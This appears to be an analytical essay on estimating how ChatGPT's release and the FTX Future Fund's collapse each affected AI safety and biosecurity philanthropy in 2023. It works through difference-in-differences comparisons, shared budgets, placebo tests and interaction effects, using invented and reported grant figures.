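In this invented example, ordinary growth and the loss of the Future Fund have the same effect on both causes, and ChatGPT affects only AI safety:

| | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Before | $100 | $60 |
| Ordinary growth | +$10 | +$10 |
| Loss of the Future Fund | −$30 | −$30 |
| ChatGPT | +$15 | $0 |
| After | $95 | $40 |

An analyst would see only the first and last rows. AI safety funding fell by $5, so a before-and-after comparison would suggest that ChatGPT had no effect on funding or even reduced it. Subtracting the change in biosecurity funding, which fell by $20, gives the correct answer, D = −5 − (−20) = $15.

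This estimate is right only because, without ChatGPT, funding for both causes would have changed by the same amount. By June 2022, the Future Fund had actually given $30 million to biosecurity and recovery from catastrophes, and about $20 million to AI. If each cause had lost the amount it had received and nothing else had changed, D would be $10 million, and the analyst would credit ChatGPT with an increase that never happened.

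The answer also depends on whether the analyst assumes that, without ChatGPT, funding for both fields would have changed by the same dollar amount or the same percentage. If AI safety funding would have fallen by a third, as biosecurity funding did in the example, it would have ended at about $67, and ChatGPT's effect would be $28 instead of $15. Funding trends from earlier years, the usual guide to choosing between these assumptions, are little help here because both fields were growing fast and a few large grants could determine any year's total.

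### One budget for both causes

A worse problem is that the same funder pays for much of the work in both causes. Suppose ChatGPT brings in no new money but persuades the funder to move $15 from biosecurity to AI safety. AI safety still ends at $95, but biosecurity now ends at $25. The estimate becomes −$5 − (−$35) = $30, twice what ChatGPT added to AI safety, even though it had no effect on the two causes' combined funding.

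More generally, let τ be the amount ChatGPT adds to AI safety, and let s be the share of it that comes out of biosecurity. Then

D = τ + sτ = (1 + s)τ.

The estimate is correct if s is zero. If ChatGPT also leads the funder to give more to biosecurity, s is negative and the estimate is too low. To find s, the analyst needs to know how the funder divided its money, but that is much of what the analyst was using the comparison to find out.

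There are signs that s could be negative. Berger says that Open Philanthropy's review strengthened the case for work on catastrophic risks as a whole, including biosecurity. Language models may also have made biosecurity seem more urgent. He mentions one paper that found the models could help people with little training develop new pathogens, and another, from the research organisation RAND, that found no added risk from current models. A funder worried by the first paper might give more to biosecurity because of AI, even if that paper is wrong.

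Rubens's breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants in *Historical EA funding data* suggests that s was not large. He found that funding for AI had risen while funding for other catastrophic risks had stayed about the same as in the previous five years or so, and concluded that the extra AI money had come at the expense of other causes. A commenter doubted this because several organisations working on other catastrophic risks had shrunk. The breakdown left out the Survival and Flourishing Fund and EA Funds, so both could be right.

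Other causes share the budget too. In March 2023 Open Philanthropy was about to look for someone to lead its work on lead poisoning and related health regulations. Berger writes that it held off because it did not know what budgets the review would leave, and gave the work its own budget only six months later. If FTX or ChatGPT prolonged the review or changed its conclusions, it could also have affected lead poisoning grants, so comparing AI safety with global health would not solve the problem.

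An analyst could instead look for biosecurity funders who had nothing to do with Open Philanthropy. *How well funded is biosecurity philanthropy* estimates that foundations give roughly $1 billion a year to biosecurity, led by the Wellcome Trust with about $370 million and the Gates Foundation with about $330 million. Funders connected with effective altruism provide only about 4% of the total, but probably more than 80% of the philanthropic money for preventing the worst biological catastrophes, an estimate given with the caveat "not hugely confident".

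Wellcome and Gates did not depend on the Future Fund, and most of their biosecurity money goes to disease surveillance, vaccines and basic research on how infections work. Their grants could show what happened to medical philanthropy in 2023, but not what happens to a small field after it loses one of its main funders. The biosecurity groups most affected by FTX's collapse also rely on Open Philanthropy, so an analyst cannot use them as a comparison group that had both a similar shock and an independent funder.

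### What happens with real grants?

Two sets of real grants show how easily the method can go wrong. Open Philanthropy's *Scholarship (Various)* lists its biosecurity scholarships for 2022 and 2023. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* adds up Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants, excluding those for evaluations and benchmarks.

| Open Philanthropy's grants | 2022 | 2023 | Change in dollars | Change in percent |
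|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, without evaluations | $62.1 million | $43.4 million | −$18.7 million | −30% |
| Biosecurity scholarships | $2.4 million | $0.4 million | −$2.1 million | −85% |
| Difference | | | −$16.6 million | +55 points |

AI safety did much worse than biosecurity in dollars but much better in percentage terms. The comparison is unfair because it sets most of a research portfolio against one small scholarship programme. A proper test would use all the biosecurity grants, but we would still have to choose between dollars and percentages. Both rows cover only Open Philanthropy, so they show how a surviving funder reacted but leave out the direct loss of the Future Fund's money.

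Broader categories give no steadier answer. Longtermist grants fell by 13% between 2022 and 2024 in Rubens's original data. What that implies depends on the cause an analyst compares them with, as a commenter's figures show:

| Comparison | Its change, 2022 to 2024 | Longtermist change minus this change |
|---|---|---|
| Global health | −9% | −4 points |
| Community building and fundraising | −21% | +8 points |
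| Animal welfare | −23% | +10 points |
| Other | +23% | −36 points |

Even a perfect comparison of this kind would measure the combined effect of FTX and ChatGPT, because both events affected longtermist work but had little effect on animal welfare.

The same figures allow a placebo test, which treats each cause in turn as the one the events affected. If longtermist work was affected most, its change should stand out, but it ranks third of five. Even a first-place ranking would occur by chance one time in five, so five causes are too few to establish much.

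A database that covers AI better than other causes would add another error. Manifund says in *Announcing Trace* that its database includes many animal welfare grants because they came from the same sources, but that it has not tried to cover other causes fully. A new AI safety donor is therefore more likely to appear in it than a new biosecurity donor, so comparing the two causes would exaggerate the growth in AI safety funding.

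### Comparing kinds of AI safety work

Comparing evaluations with other technical research avoids the differences between AI and biosecurity. Both lost the Future Fund as a funder, but ChatGPT should have helped evaluations more. *Brief analysis of OP technical AI safety funding* finds that evaluations and benchmarks made up about two-thirds of Open Philanthropy's technical AI safety grants in 2024, mostly because of its call for benchmarks of language-model agents. The analysis projected $10.8 million for all other technical work that year, down 83% from 2022.

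This is some of the best numerical evidence that the new models changed what Open Philanthropy funded. But evaluations' share could have risen because one call for proposals happened to produce its grants that year, or because Open Philanthropy had become disappointed with its earlier technical grants. The projection for 2024 was also based on grants published before the year ended, so late entries could change it a great deal. Evaluations also share a budget with the other research, so the comparison may again count the same dollar twice, as a gain for evaluations and a loss for the other research.

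### Grantees with more and less FTX money

Another approach is to compare AI safety organisations that had relied on FTX with those that had not. If FTX's collapse was the main influence in 2023, the organisations that had relied on it should have lost far more funding than the others. If ChatGPT was the main influence, both groups should have gained funding, especially organisations that worked on language models or policy.

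This comparison works only if the two groups had similar prospects before November 2022. They did not, because many of the Future Fund's AI grantees were newcomers with a small grant for a single project. Suppose that half of new projects and a tenth of established ones end within two years, whoever funds them. The Future Fund's grantees would then have done worse than the other group in 2023 even if FTX had survived.

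An analyst could match each FTX grantee with an organisation of the same age, size and subject that FTX did not fund, but there are few good matches. For example, no organisation without FTX's money had the same role in the public debate as the Center for AI Safety. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, started only in 2023. McAleese's *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* lists an $882,000 grant to it from the Survival and Flourishing Fund that year, but Apollo has no 2022 funding for comparison.

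Other funders also tried to help the groups that had lost most. The Alignment Research Center planned to return $1.25 million to FTX's creditors, and Open Philanthropy granted it the same amount in November 2022. This suggests that the grant replaced the FTX money, although Open Philanthropy may have chosen the figure for another reason. If funders often replaced FTX money, the organisations that had received it would appear to have lost little, and an analyst would underestimate the damage from the collapse.

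The collapse also affected grantees without FTX money. They had to compete with former Future Fund grantees for the remaining money, and Open Philanthropy applied its higher bar to both groups. If the collapse cut both groups' funding by 20%, a comparison between them would show no difference and miss the effect entirely.

A more ambitious study could combine the two methods by comparing grantees with and without FTX money in both AI safety and biosecurity. The difference between the two biosecurity groups would estimate the effect of losing FTX's money. Subtracting it from the difference between the two AI safety groups would show whether ChatGPT helped FTX's former AI grantees more than it helped other AI grantees. It would still not show how much ChatGPT helped AI safety grantees overall, which is the quantity in dispute.

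### What later models can show

Companies kept releasing more capable models after 2023, and no large AI safety funder collapsed just before those releases. If funding rose after each release, it would be more plausible that ChatGPT had also raised funding and that FTX's collapse obscured the increase.

There is good evidence that later models influenced grants. Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* for technical AI safety research begins with the prediction that 2025, like 2024, would bring the most capable AI system in history, possibly several times over. One of the request's two motivations was to find safety techniques for language-model agents with near-human ability. The request therefore seems unlikely to be a response to FTX.

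However, model releases make a poor natural experiment when funders expect them. Open Philanthropy was reacting to the general pace of progress, and the next model might arrive within weeks, so there was no quiet period before each release to compare with the period after it. A funder who expects a better model in June may approve a grant in April. Comparing May with July would then show no change, even though the model was the reason for the grant.

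New models also made some donors richer, so those donors might have given more because they were alarmed, because they had more money, or both. An estimate of the total effect of AI progress on funding would include both reasons, but an analyst testing whether alarm about new models leads donors to give more would have to control for the increase in wealth.

We also cannot tell from later growth in funding how much donors gave in 2023 because of ChatGPT, since they could have responded weakly in 2023 and strongly in 2025. ChatGPT was the first system of its kind that many people used, while later models reached an audience that already knew about chatbots. Open Philanthropy also had more staff by 2025, so it could make more grants even if its concern about AI had not grown.

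### Which way is the comparison wrong?

The Future Fund's closure can hide an increase due to ChatGPT in some measures and look like an effect of ChatGPT in others.

| Measure | Likely effect of FTX's collapse | What happens if an analyst credits the whole change to ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Total from all funders | Down | Underestimates any increase |
| Total from surviving funders | Up, as they take on old Future Fund projects | Probably overestimates the increase |
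| Number of new funds | Up | Overestimates the increase |
| Catastrophic risks' share of Open Philanthropy's money | Up | Overestimates the increase |
| Applications to the remaining funders | Up | Overestimates new interest in the field |
| Share of money going to evaluations or policy | Little change | Probably the least distorted |

The second row is less certain than the others because Open Philanthropy also had fewer assets, which reduced what it could spend. Leaving out the Future Fund therefore removes only one of the distortions in the total.

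The main funders gave $80 million to AI safety in 2023, by McAleese's count. Given that FTX had collapsed, ChatGPT's effect on that total is $80 million minus what the surviving funders would have given without ChatGPT, or F(1,1) − F(0,1) in the notation used earlier. Only F(0,1) is unknown. The table uses several guesses for it, starting from the $73 million that Open Philanthropy gave in 2022 and the $12 million from the other two surviving funders.

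| What the surviving funders would have done without ChatGPT | Total in 2023 | ChatGPT's implied effect |
|---|---|---|
| Given the same as in 2022 | $85 million | −$5 million |
| Open Philanthropy funds only the 55% of its earlier grants that meet the new bar | $52 million | +$28 million |
| The same, but good opportunities grow by 50% | $72 million | +$8 million |
| The same again, with 55% of the Future Fund's $32 million added | $90 million | −$10 million |

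None of these guesses is extreme, but some imply that ChatGPT raised funding and others that it lowered it. Where the result is negative, a guess is probably too high, since it is hard to see why ChatGPT would have reduced these donors' grants. For example, the $90 million in the last row is unlikely because Open Philanthropy had too few staff to fund every project above its bar. The 55% is also uncertain because it covers all longtermist grants, not just those for AI.

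### When no unique split exists

So far, these comparisons have treated FTX and ChatGPT as if each had its own fixed effect. They may have changed each other's effects. Suppose, with invented figures, that AI safety would have received these amounts in 2023:

| | FTX survives | FTX collapses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI does not release ChatGPT | $100 | $60 |
| OpenAI releases ChatGPT | $120 | $95 |

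ChatGPT adds $20 to funding if FTX survives and $35 if it collapses. The extra $15 is the interaction between the two events. It may come from funding for good projects that the collapse had left without money.

The two events together reduce funding from $100 to $95. Counting FTX first attributes a $40 loss to the collapse and a $35 gain to ChatGPT. Counting ChatGPT first attributes a $20 gain to ChatGPT and a $25 loss to the collapse. Both describe the table correctly. The Shapley value averages the two, giving −$32.50 for FTX and +$27.50 for ChatGPT. This average divides the interaction equally by convention, so it doesn't show how much of the interaction either event caused.

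The interaction could also have been negative, so even its sign is unknown. The Future Fund's former grantees took up Cotra's time at Open Philanthropy in ChatGPT's first two months, which may have kept her from acting on the new interest in AI. The scandal could also have discouraged wealthy people from giving to a field that Bankman-Fried had supported, just as ChatGPT was making them curious about it.

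A different difficulty arises if either event would have been enough by itself. Suppose Open Philanthropy would have kept 30% of its money for catastrophic risks if neither event had happened, but 40% after either or both. Neither event would then have made a difference once the other had happened, yet together they would have raised the share by ten percentage points. In that case, the question of which event caused the increase has no good answer, even though what would have happened in each scenario is clear.

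### Hundreds of grants, very few funders

A database of hundreds of AI safety grants can make these estimates look more precise than they are, because most of the money came from a few sources. In McAleese's 2023 count, Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $76 million of the $80 million total (95%), and three people provided most of that money.

When Open Philanthropy changes its bar for funding, it may change its decision on dozens of applications at once, so those decisions are not independent reactions to FTX or ChatGPT. Treating them as independent in a standard error calculation would make the margin of error much too small. It makes more sense to count each funder as one observation, but two or three funders are too few for any statistical test to be convincing.

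A single grant can also noticeably affect the results. According to McAleese's overview, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's median AI safety grant is about $100,000, but a few much larger grants raise the average to $274,000. Open Philanthropy's grants are larger still. Moving one of them from December to January could change the apparent trend more than a hundred decisions by the Long-Term Future Fund would.

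Studying how each funder made its decisions is therefore more promising than collecting more grant data, though funders may not know which event changed their minds. An analyst can learn more about Open Philanthropy's reasons from Moskovitz's February 2023 comment than from another year of grant totals.

### The case for ChatGPT

One could argue that ChatGPT mattered more because FTX's collapse does not explain the British taskforce's £100 million or funders' new interest in evaluations and policy work.

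The private totals fit this view better than they first appear to. If Open Philanthropy's new bar had cut its AI grants by 45% and nothing had offset the cut, the remaining funders would have given far less than $80 million in 2023. Tallinn also gave much more than his pledge required. The loss of one funder cannot explain why funding kept growing for years afterwards.

However, cryptocurrency prices may explain Tallinn's increase, and the steepest growth fits the release of later models better than that of ChatGPT. The argument is most convincing for government programmes and funders' choice of subjects, and least convincing for the amount of private money in 2023.

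### The case for FTX

The evidence for the opposing view begins in November 2022, when Open Philanthropy and the Long-Term Future Fund both decided to raise their bars for funding. Moskovitz and Berger later gave the Future Fund's collapse as a reason to favour work on catastrophic risks, and Moskovitz did not mention ChatGPT.

There was also little new private money to attribute to ChatGPT. The new funds brought in far less than the Future Fund would have given, and early-career researchers were short of funding, as one would expect after a major funder disappears.

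This case leaves out the fall in Open Philanthropy's assets, which would probably have made Open Philanthropy stricter about grants even without FTX's collapse. The collapse also doesn't explain the calls for research on language models. It can explain Tallinn's larger donations only if he was trying to replace the Future Fund, and he never said he was.

For private grants in 2023, the case for FTX is stronger, because FTX's collapse explains both the fall in the total and the decisions made before ChatGPT. But private funding might still have fallen much further without ChatGPT. Complete grant records would not settle this, because they would not show what Open Philanthropy and Tallinn would have done if ChatGPT had not been released. Open Philanthropy's budget proposals from before and after the release on 30 November 2022 might settle it, as might an explanation from Tallinn of why he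 gave so much more than he had promised.
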